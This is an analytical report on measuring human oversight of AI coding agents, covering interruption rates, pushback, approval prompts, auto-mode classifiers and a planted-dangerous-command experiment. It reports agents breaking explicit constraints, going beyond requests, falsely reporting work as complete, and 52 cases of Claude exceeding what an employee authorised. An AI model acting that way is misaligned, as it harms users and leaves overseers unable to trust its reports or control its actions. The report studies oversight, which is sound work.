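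Anthropic's June 2026 study measured how work per instruction varied with the user's expertise, but it did not count interventions. In sessions from about 235,000 people, Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

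Much of that difference comes from what experts work on. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to 41%, so an expert would get about seven actions, rather than 12, for every five a novice got.

Claude rated users' expertise by how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A precise brief gives an agent more to do before it has to return to the user, so some of the link between expertise and work per instruction may come from how Claude rated expertise. The third signal would be a bigger problem for anyone who used these ratings to explain intervention rates, because correcting the agent is an intervention.

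Still, a company's published figures can change because its mix of users changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a job takes 60 actions, and novices get 5 actions per prompt while experts get 12. A novice then sends 12 prompts per job and an expert sends 5. If 80% of users are novices, the average job takes 10.6 prompts. If more experts adopt the product and the split becomes even, the average falls by a fifth, to 8.5. An influx of novices would raise the average and might hide a real improvement in the agent.

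The same person's rating can also vary by task. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude let them take on work outside their specialisms, such as a backend engineer building a complex user interface. Their ratings would be lower on those tasks, and the June findings suggest they would get less done per instruction. This could have made the fall in human turns among staff smaller, which counts in favour of that series as an indicator of autonomy.

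A high number of actions per prompt also does not always mean that the user wrote a good brief. An expert who specifies a job thoroughly can set off a long run, but so can a user who says "do whatever you think best". Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

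### OpenAI's account without an interruption rate

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex but does not report how often they interrupt it. It describes delegation in terms of the length of the tasks people request, how long agents run, and how many agents a person runs at once.

To estimate task length, the researchers had a model read requests from a random 0.1% of individual accounts that allowed training on their data, and judge how long an experienced person would need without AI. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, calls such estimates "directional rather than exact".

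The estimates cover the work people asked Codex to do, whether or not it finished. The share also depends on how much people use the product. If one request in 200 is for a full day's work, a user who sends 20 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and a user who sends 60 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore explain part of the twelvefold rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

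Running time measures how long agents work for each person. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total, while those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Johnston and colleagues excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes because they often meant the agent was waiting for its user. They kept shorter gaps, so an agent that waited 20 minutes for an answer in the middle of a turn could be counted as working.

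The third measure, the number of agents a person runs at once, separates OpenAI's staff most sharply from other users. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of users on business plans never had two agents working at the same time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI staff. Among the staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week. These figures are weekly peaks, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds is enough to count, so they do not show how many agents people usually run at once.

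OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, extensive training and colleagues who share what works. Johnston and colleagues accept that these employees are unrepresentative, but think they show what use may look like once others have the same advantages. They also argue that if the model's capability alone determined adoption, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever the same model was available. The differences between groups are good evidence that autonomy depends on the workplace as well as the model. An intervention rate for OpenAI's own staff, if the company published one, would therefore be a poor guide to how its customers work.

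### Five agents and one person watching

Running several agents at once can lower the intervention rate for each of them even if none of them improves. Suppose an agent makes two mistakes an hour that its user would stop if she saw them happening. If she watches one agent constantly, she interrupts it twice an hour. If she runs five and divides her attention equally, they make ten such mistakes an hour between them, but she sees and stops only two on average, or 0.4 per agent.

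| | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per hour | 2 | 10 |
| Interruptions per hour of her time | 2 | 2 |
| Interruptions per agent-hour | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mistakes missed as they happen | 0 | 8 |

The rate per agent-hour has fallen by 80%, and the rate per session would have fallen equally if sessions had stayed the same length. But she is intervening as often as before. Some of the eight mistakes she missed will lead to pushback later, some she will quietly fix herself, and some she may never find.

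Staff at the AI companies already have little time to supervise each hour of agent work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did, so an employee who did nothing but watch could spend ten minutes on each agent-hour. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

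This may already have affected the internal series from 2025. Some of the employees interviewed that August always had at least a few copies of Claude running, and if the habit spread before December, it would have helped bring interventions per session down from 5.4. Intervention rates broken down by the number of agents each person was running would help test this, but Anthropic did not publish them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it is also harder to measure how long each task takes when developers work on several at once.

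A more favourable explanation for a low rate among people with many agents is that they prepare better. The heaviest user in Deng's sample averaged 2.3 main agents at a time, compared with 1.5 or fewer for each of his six colleagues, and often had ten or more terminal sessions open. He wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, after which an agent would sometimes run for one to three hours while he started others. His interventions may well have been rare because his agents needed fewer of them. But he had moved the human effort to the beginning, where a count of interventions does not include it.

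Deng also used a script that feeds an agent the same prompt file repeatedly until the job is done. He warns that this can inflate the number of active agents when one keeps running without doing real work, and that messages written by software can be hard to tell from messages a person typed. A spot check of 100 of his messages found no obvious mix-ups. In a log with many software-written messages, mistaking them for typed ones would inflate the count of human turns.

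When a person has too many agents to attend to, the agents also wait. Citing the October study, Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays, not 80% of the agents' time, to such waits. An agent that asks a question and then sits idle for 40 minutes depends on its user, but a count of interventions does not measure that dependence.

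## Open-source developers: the same measures in public session logs

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their logs private, so outsiders cannot check their figures by counting the interventions themselves. SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of coding-agent sessions, is public. About 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code, so it provides a second measurement of the product Anthropic studied. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, but in SWE-chat users interrupted Claude more often than it asked questions. Users waited for the agent to finish and then told it what was wrong much more often than they interrupted it or it asked a question.

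### How a session becomes public

To take part, a developer installs and turns on an open-source logging tool from the company Entire.io. While she works with an agent, the tool records her prompts and the agent's replies and tool calls. When she commits code (saves a set of changes to the project's history), the tool stores the record on a separate branch of the repository and marks which committed lines the agent wrote. If the repository is public on GitHub, the researchers' software finds and downloads the record. The researchers include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and they remove names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the data.

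The September 2026 version of the dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, from 707 repositories and 589 users. Users average about 30 sessions each, so a few prolific people could strongly influence any rate. The dataset excludes sessions in which the developer discarded everything the agent produced, because nothing was committed.

### Similar rates whether the agent wrote all the code or none

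Baumann and colleagues calculated their intervention rates from Claude Code sessions only, to make them comparable with Anthropic's. They sorted sessions by the share of committed code the agent wrote, which was zero in "human-only" sessions, at least 99% in "vibe coding" sessions, and anything in between in "collaborative" sessions.

Users interrupted Claude in 4.5% of turns overall, with rates from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on the coding mode. Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in every mode. They interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. This is the sum of the two rates (4.5% + 45.7%), because the researchers looked for pushback only in prompts that did not follow an interruption.

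The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, but the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, longer than Anthropic's. Ranking the two groups of users on autonomy by turn length would therefore give different results depending on the percentile.

Intervention rates vary surprisingly little with the coding mode. Anyone who followed only those rates between February and September 2026 would have missed a large change in how people used agents, because vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions to over 50% while the rates of interruptions, questions and pushback stayed roughly level.

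It may not have been a change in autonomy, though, because the share of code an agent writes only measures who typed the code. A user who dictates every edit in a prompt also ends up with code written entirely by the agent, and users typed more per committed line when vibe coding than in the other modes.

### Why the order is reversed

Among the users Anthropic studied, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9% as users gained experience, and the agent's questions were more common than interruptions. SWE-chat shows the reverse, with more interruptions than questions, but its interruption rate is slightly below Anthropic's range. The reversal therefore comes from a shortage of questions, and explanations that only predict more interruptions don't account for much of it. Baumann and colleagues call the low share of agent stops surprising.

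One such explanation is that SWE-chat's users are early adopters. People who install a new tool to log their agents are probably experienced, and Anthropic's results suggest that experienced users interrupt more. Yet these users interrupted about as often as Anthropic's newcomers. They could still differ in another way that affects questions, such as writing clearer requests. A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes large differences between developers plausible. These differences accounted for 27.6% of the variance in how much autonomy developers reported giving agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2.1%. But neither SWE-chat nor Anthropic's study has the data to test whether clearer requests explain the gap.

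The dataset leaves out sessions that users abandoned altogether, and including them would probably make the reversal larger. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores, one of the most common problems was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful. The missing sessions probably contain many more such interruptions. If they made up 10% of all turns and had an interruption rate of 20%, the overall rate would be about 6% instead of 4.5%, though nobody can check this from the dataset.

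About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, so one company's habits could distort the totals. They would have to be extreme to cause the reversal. The gap between interruptions and questions is 1.4 percentage points. If the repository supplied 16% of the turns and the gap everywhere else were zero, the gap within the repository would be:

1.4 / 0.16 = 8.75 points

For example, this repository's developers might interrupt in 10% of turns, and Claude might ask in about 1%. The paper gives no separate rates for the repository, but anyone can remove it from the public data and recalculate.

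The two studies also cover different periods. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and Entire.io launched its tool on 10 February 2026, eight days before Anthropic published. If newer versions of Claude had gradually stopped asking questions, the rate in SWE-chat should have declined over the following months, but it was stable from January to September. A change in Claude could explain the difference between the studies only if the rate dropped suddenly at about the time Anthropic's data ended.

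The type of work may matter more. Agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in only 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. The most common specific request was to understand existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for new code. If Anthropic's users asked for more new code, Claude would have had more to ask about. Users also interrupted more often on code-writing turns, so the type of work affects both the question rate and the interruption rate. The paper's text gives no interruption rate for those turns, but the dataset could show whether questions outnumber interruptions on them.

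### What counts as a question

The most likely cause is that the two studies recognised questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification stop is a call to Claude Code's tool for structured questions. If the agent on the booking website had ended an ordinary message with "Should I also convert the exports already on the server?", a count of tool calls would have missed it. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and sort the reasons for stopping, which could pick up questions in plain text. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it identified clarification questions when it compared them with interruptions, so outsiders can check only Baumann and colleagues' method.

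SWE-chat contains 8,601 calls to the question tool, or 3.8 for every 100 prompts. If all the calls came from Claude Code, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of prompts, the rate would be 5.4 per 100 Claude Code prompts. Both rates are higher than the published 3.0% to 3.2%, probably because the published figures count a turn with several questions once. Under Anthropic's rule, each question ends a turn, so three questions about one job would count as three stops. Counting every call could therefore make questions as common as interruptions, or more common.

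Claude Code's Plan Mode creates a similar problem. The tool call that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of all calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often interrupt as the agent moves from planning to execution. One could equally say that the agent stopped to show its plan and the user rejected it.

The table shows the effect of counting a plan as a stop by the agent. It uses 3.1% as the published question rate and assumes that no turn has both a question and a plan.

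| How plans count | Agent stops | User interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Interrupted plans count as agent stops | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| All plans count as agent stops | 4.4–5.0% | 3.8% |

The last row is a range because the paper gives the number of plans (2,966) only for all agents combined, and Claude Code's share of prompts is uncertain. These estimates are rough, but they show that a reasonable change of definition can remove the reversal.

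### Ten corrections after the turn for every interruption

Counts of questions and interruptions both omit pushback after a turn has ended, and this omission matters more than the order of the two. SWE-chat contains about ten such messages for every interruption, so a count of interruptions alone would include only 9% of the interventions that Baumann and colleagues recorded. A company could truthfully advertise that its agent worked without interruption in more than 95% of turns, even if users objected to the result in nearly half of them.

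The pushback figure is an estimate, because a small language model labelled the messages. It classified each one, based on the message and the conversation before it, as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. In one correction, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field available in an interface it was using. In one rejection, the user undid work the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach. Corrections also include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so pushback does not always mean the agent made a mistake.

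On a test set of 100 messages labelled by people, the model was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback at all. Suppose that it mislabels 21% of each kind of message, and let *p* be the true rate:

0.79*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*) = 45.7%

The solution is about 43%. Even if every error were a false alarm, the true rate would be about 25%, more than five times the interruption rate. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but it is still clear that most correction happens after the turn.

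Frequent pushback can also occur in successful sessions. Another model scored each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions got at least 50. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects details of how the agent carries it out. Such a user may push back many times and still get exactly the code they wanted.

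Comparing the two releases supports this. In the April version, Baumann and colleagues found pushback or interruptions in 44% of turns, and 44% of the code the agents produced survived into commits. In the September version, pushback or interruptions rose to 50% of turns and code survival rose to 59%, so people objected more often but also kept more of the code. Intervention rates hardly changed from month to month within the September data, so the increase between versions probably reflects the hundreds of added repositories, or a difference in labelling, more than a change in how strict users were.

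### What users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what pushback was about in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from the first months of SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors with a built-in agent. The results are therefore not independent of SWE-chat's, though most of the sessions are new.

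A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. An episode qualified only if the developer's messages showed the departure. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, reducing the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Code editor | Terminal |
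|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 3% | 2% | 4% |

An episode can belong to several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues described similar problems. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%).

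The third row of the table shows why interruptions are a poor guide to these failures. In one case, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature worked, and it replied that all ten tasks were complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error about a missing database column. Nobody could have interrupted the agent to prevent this mistake, because the false claim was its closing message. When an agent wrongly reports success, the turn ends without an interruption, and only pushback reveals the problem.

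Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, without damaging the system. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. They also report that 91.5% of visible resolutions required explicit pushback, and they conclude that safety depends on developers watching. Much of the 91.5% figure results from how an episode is defined. If an agent notices its own error and fixes it before the developer complains, there is usually no episode to count, so the figure does not show how often agents correct themselves. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution, but this does not mean that most problems went unsolved, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

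Their definition also gives a much lower rate than Baumann and colleagues' does. They found 0.051 episodes per turn in terminal sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, and they cite a pushback rate of 41% for SWE-chat's first release. One episode can cover several complaints about the same problem, and the second pass removed nearly half the candidates. The correction rate on largely the same logs could therefore be 5% or 41%, depending on whether one counts well-supported breakdowns or individual objections.

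The fitted rate of episodes fell by about 0.12 per turn over the 15 months from February 2025 to April 2026. Terminal sessions made up a growing share of the data over that period, and they had 0.051 episodes per turn, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions. A complete switch from editors to terminals would by itself have lowered the rate by 0.08, so a partial switch, rather than growing reliability, could account for some of the decline. The researchers did repeat their analysis of failure types separately for editors and terminals, and broken constraints grew as a share of episodes in both.

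Although the rate is lower in terminals, damage there more often reached the wider project or external systems. Among episodes that damaged something, 31% in terminals affected the wider project, for example by putting work on the wrong branch, compared with 13% in editors. Another 8% in terminals reached external systems such as cloud services, compared with 2% in editors.

### Corrections that leave no message

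Users can also correct an agent's work by fixing or discarding it themselves, without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases because they do not appear in their logs, and they warn that this undercounts some problems more than others. People are likely to complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may quietly repair a small coding error, especially in an editor where the code is already in front of them. The 23% figure for faulty code in editors is therefore probably too low.

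SWE-chat links sessions to commits, which makes some of these silent corrections detectable. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits in order and compared the result with what developers committed. Developers deleted about 30% of the lines the agents had produced. The researchers examined 100 deletions to check whether the code had just moved elsewhere, and in 92 of them it did not reappear in any form.

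Agents also write temporary code that nobody means to keep, so a deleted line was not always rejected. In vibe coding sessions, 65% of the agent's code survived, compared with 56% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have produced better code in the vibe coding sessions or that users may have checked it less. A low intervention rate has the same two possible explanations, so adding the survival rate doesn't tell them apart. Their security scan gives some reason to worry that users checked less, because vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many potential vulnerabilities per line as collaborative ones.

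Commercial telemetry can cover private company code, which SWE-chat leaves out, but it may record even less about what users meant. Jellyfish Research, part of a firm that sells analytics about engineering teams, could not tell from its 2026 Claude Code data whether a user had interrupted the agent or added context. It instead measured supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a person was active. Supervision was low (30% or less) in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary turns.

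Much of that difference arises because the same amount of user activity makes up a smaller share of a longer turn. A user who is active for two minutes accounts for half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 94-minute one, even if she gives the agent the same guidance. Time spent reading the output without typing may not be counted. The run of more than three hours that was waiting for an automated build would also count as lightly supervised, although for most of that time the agent was doing nothing that anyone could have corrected.

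## Approval prompts: what happens to the rate when the default changes

The number of approval prompts depends heavily on the product's settings, although prompts ought to leave the clearest record of supervision in any log, because the agent cannot continue until somebody answers. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the most important of those settings in Claude Code, making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews many of the actions that used to need the user's approval. OpenAI had released a comparable feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April. A count of human approvals that spans either change will fall steeply, even if the agent, its users and their work stay the same.

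### When a coding agent has to ask

According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the old default required approval for every file edit and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, describes the fixed order in which auto mode handles actions. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or ask about particular actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions. The second model, called the classifier, allows or blocks almost everything else.

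Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit inside chosen folders and run local commands. It has to request approval for anything outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website or editing a file elsewhere. Under Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

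That phrase would not quite fit Claude Code. In manual mode, the programmer with the booking website would have refused the invoice edit at a prompt. In auto mode, the edit goes ahead without any review because the file is inside her project. Anthropic reasons that users can check such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The log would therefore contain no refusal of the edit, either from her or from an automated check.

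Users also reduce the number of prompts themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so prompts were already becoming less common before the default changed.

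Auto mode sets these very broad rules aside, so for someone who had allowed every command, switching to it adds a check where there was none. Their count of approval prompts stays close to zero, although more of the agent's work is now reviewed.

### From 720 requests to three

Codex sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times as often in manual mode as under Auto-review, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The paper illustrates the difference with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

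| Per 10,000 actions | Manual approval | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach a person | 720 | 3 |
| Actions per such request | 14 | 3,333 |
| Denials by the automated reviewer | 0 | 7 |

Trębacz and colleagues point out that these ratios depend on the work and on how much the sandbox allows. Still, this team's human approvals would drop by more than 99% on the day of the switch, even though the model, users and tasks stayed the same. A company could truthfully announce that its agent now completed 3,333 actions between requests for approval, up from 14.

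The charted rate of interventions would drop too, because interventions include refusals. If OpenAI's staff had refused 3% of requests, the rate among Claude Code users, they would have made about 22 refusals per 10,000 actions under manual approval. Under Auto-review they could make three at most. The seven automated denials also stop or redirect the agent, but a count of human interventions would exclude them.

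Some automated denials enforce a person's instruction. If a Claude Code user types "don't push", the classifier blocks every attempt to push (send changes to the shared repository) until the user lifts the restriction. One instruction can therefore produce several denials, all of which the log records as the classifier's.

In Codex, an analyst who counts interrupted turns without checking what interrupted them could overstate human intervention. When the automated reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50 within a turn, OpenAI's software ends the turn with an interrupt.

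Nor can one simply add the automated denials back in and treat the total as the old rate. Gusto, a software company, found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts after mid-May 2026. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But in tests published in March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 tool calls would have about a 10% chance of containing a denial through false alarms alone:

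1 − 0.996^26 = 9.9%

The classifier has changed since March. One Gusto engineer said its interventions in his sessions made sense, and his account is better evidence than the 10%, which could be mostly mistakes.

### Several breaks in one series

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that the new default had taken effect. It was the largest change for individual subscribers, but Anthropic's list of Claude Code updates includes several others that would also affect a chart of human actions.

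| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Approvals and refusals fall |
| 17 September | A new "send now" key stops the current turn and delivers waiting messages | Interruptions rise |
| 23 September | The same key moves running tools to the background and no longer cancels the turn | Interruptions fall back |
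| 23 September | Some prompts about dangerous deletions expire after two minutes, and the command does not run | Refusals appear that nobody made |
| 28 September | Auto mode becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan | Approvals fall among business customers |
| Late October | Auto mode becomes the default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Approvals fall in those apps |
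| 6 November | A new optional setting denies any action that would have waited for approval | Prompts disappear for those who use it |

For six days in September, pressing one key sent the user's message and cancelled the agent's turn. After that, the same key sent the message without cancelling the turn, so a user who kept the same habits would have gone from interrupting the agent to steering it.

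Auto mode also changes how often the agent stops itself, since it nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarification questions, according to Anthropic. If the company repeated its February comparison of questions with interruptions, it might find fewer questions for this reason alone. Outsiders could look for a drop after 14 August in the public session logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, but the logs run only to September and so cover just a few weeks after that date.

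Anthropic has published one figure for the combined effect. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on the company's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. "Interruptions" here seems to mean pauses in the agent's work, but in the February study it meant users stopping the agent, so comparing the two figures would mean comparing different events. Removing eight of every nine pauses is enough to make the remaining stretches nine times as long, even if the agent is no more capable. Vorwerck also published a week before the default changed, when most people in auto mode had chosen it, and they may have been giving the agent longer jobs anyway.

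People who had already set a different default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, so the drop in a company-wide chart would be smaller than the difference between the two modes. The size of the drop would depend on how many people had never changed the setting.

Manual approvals no longer come from a representative sample of users or tasks. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks each tool call himself when a session involves live infrastructure. Claude Code also resumes prompting after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, so some of the remaining prompts come from sessions where it has already blocked several actions.

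This selection can greatly change the refusal rate. Suppose users receive 1,000 requests and refuse 10 of the 960 routine ones and 20 of the 40 risky ones, for a refusal rate of 3%. If an automated reviewer takes over the routine requests and people judge the risky ones as before, their refusal rate rises to 50%. A reader might conclude that the agent had become much less trustworthy, although neither the agent nor anyone's judgement had changed.

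### What an approval meant before the change

Approvals were an unreliable measure of trust even before the default changed. Anthropic reported acceptance rates of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, so refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Anthropic presents the later figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but a vendor could present the same change as growing reliability, on the grounds that people were finding less to refuse.

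The approval rate could reflect careful review or none at all. If 3% of requests deserved a refusal, users who read every request carefully would approve 97%, but so would users who read none and refused 3% at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users were writing more rules to let routine commands through, and from March some of those most tired of approving things could switch to auto mode. That should have left a larger share of doubtful requests and more attentive people reviewing them, which if anything should have lowered the approval rate. The rate rose anyway. The agent's requests may have improved, people may have become less attentive, or an influx of new users may have outweighed the effects of the rules and auto mode. The two published percentages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

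Anthropic's better evidence of habit is a comparison between two kinds of prompt. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, but they rejected only 3% of requests for a single permission. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but the gap exaggerates the difference. Rejecting a plan is the ordinary way to ask for a revision, so a user who wants one extra test added counts among the 39%. A plan also contains more to object to. If it had 16 steps, and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject the plan 39% of the time without reading any more carefully:

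1 − 0.97^16 = 39%

Neither percentage covers sessions without prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the product to stop asking about a shell command. Anthropic found in February that full auto-approve was more common among experienced users, so newer users probably answered a disproportionate share of the remaining prompts.

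### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Testing whether people read prompts requires knowing in advance which ones they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

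The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures allow a full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Every session in this experiment included one command that the user should have refused, and in 910 sessions the user approved it. In an ordinary log, those 910 approvals would look the same as approvals of harmless commands, and the sessions would count toward an intervention rate as evidence that the agent could be left alone. The absence of an intervention therefore does not show that none was needed. Outsiders usually can't prove from a published rate that interventions were missed, because they don't know how many were needed, but this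 experiment fixed that number in advance.

Human approvers added very little to the classifier, which alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 89.6% (943 commands). An agent with both would therefore have looked more closely supervised than one with only the classifier, but would have been almost no safer against these commands.

Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. If repeated prompting causes the decline, a product that asks more often could get fewer refusals per prompt because its users have stopped reading, and so appear more trustworthy.

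However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between people and does not show that anyone's attention faded. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have refused just as rarely at the start. The vendor could have ruled this out by choosing the command's position at random before each session and making sure every tester reached it, but Anthropic does not report how the vendor decided when to show the command.

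The 5% also rests on a fairly small group. Suppose that refusals never exceeded 17% at any stage, and let *s* be the share of testers who saw the command after 50 or more prompts. The largest value of *s* that fits the overall result satisfies:

0.17(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s* = 13.6%

That gives 28%, or about 300 people, of whom about 15 refused. If the group was near that size, the fall from 17% is too large to be chance, but if it was much smaller, the exact figure is less certain. Planting several commands in each session would have helped, though testers who noticed the first might have started looking for others.

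### How far the experiment reaches

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it chose to compare the classifier with people clicking through prompts because that comparison best served its purpose. It did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or how often the classifier blocked them in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March suggests the classifier rarely blocks harmless commands, but that figure comes from a different test and an earlier version.

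The testers also had little at stake because they were not working on their own code. Someone who approves the deletion of a stranger's practice files might read more carefully if the files were her own, so 13.6% is probably too low for an engineer working on a live database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual and raised the rate.

Anthropic's March tests give limited evidence about people who did have something at stake. They included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. Some came to light because the employee refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these cases, but the tests cannot show how many they miss. The classifier let through 17% of the 52, or about nine, and Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human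 review" on high-stakes infrastructure. The company still recommends that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This shows that harmful actions also got through when people were approving real work. It is weaker evidence that auto mode is safer, because both percentages depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. For example, six harmful sessions are 6.3% of 95 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 250. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily over minor matters, the two modes could have caused equal harm. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

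These weaknesses matter a great deal for the claim that the classifier outperforms people, but much less for interpreting intervention rates. Even if engineers working on their own code refused dangerous commands five times as often as the testers did, they would still approve 32% of them.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that a reviewer that catches 89% still misses 11%, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims. In March, he had argued for a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules, saying that AI-based protections don't behave the same way every time. If such a sandbox refused everything outside its limits, it would reduce human approvals to zero, just as a lenient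 classifier would.

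## Tool calls on Anthropic's API: how often a human appears to be involved

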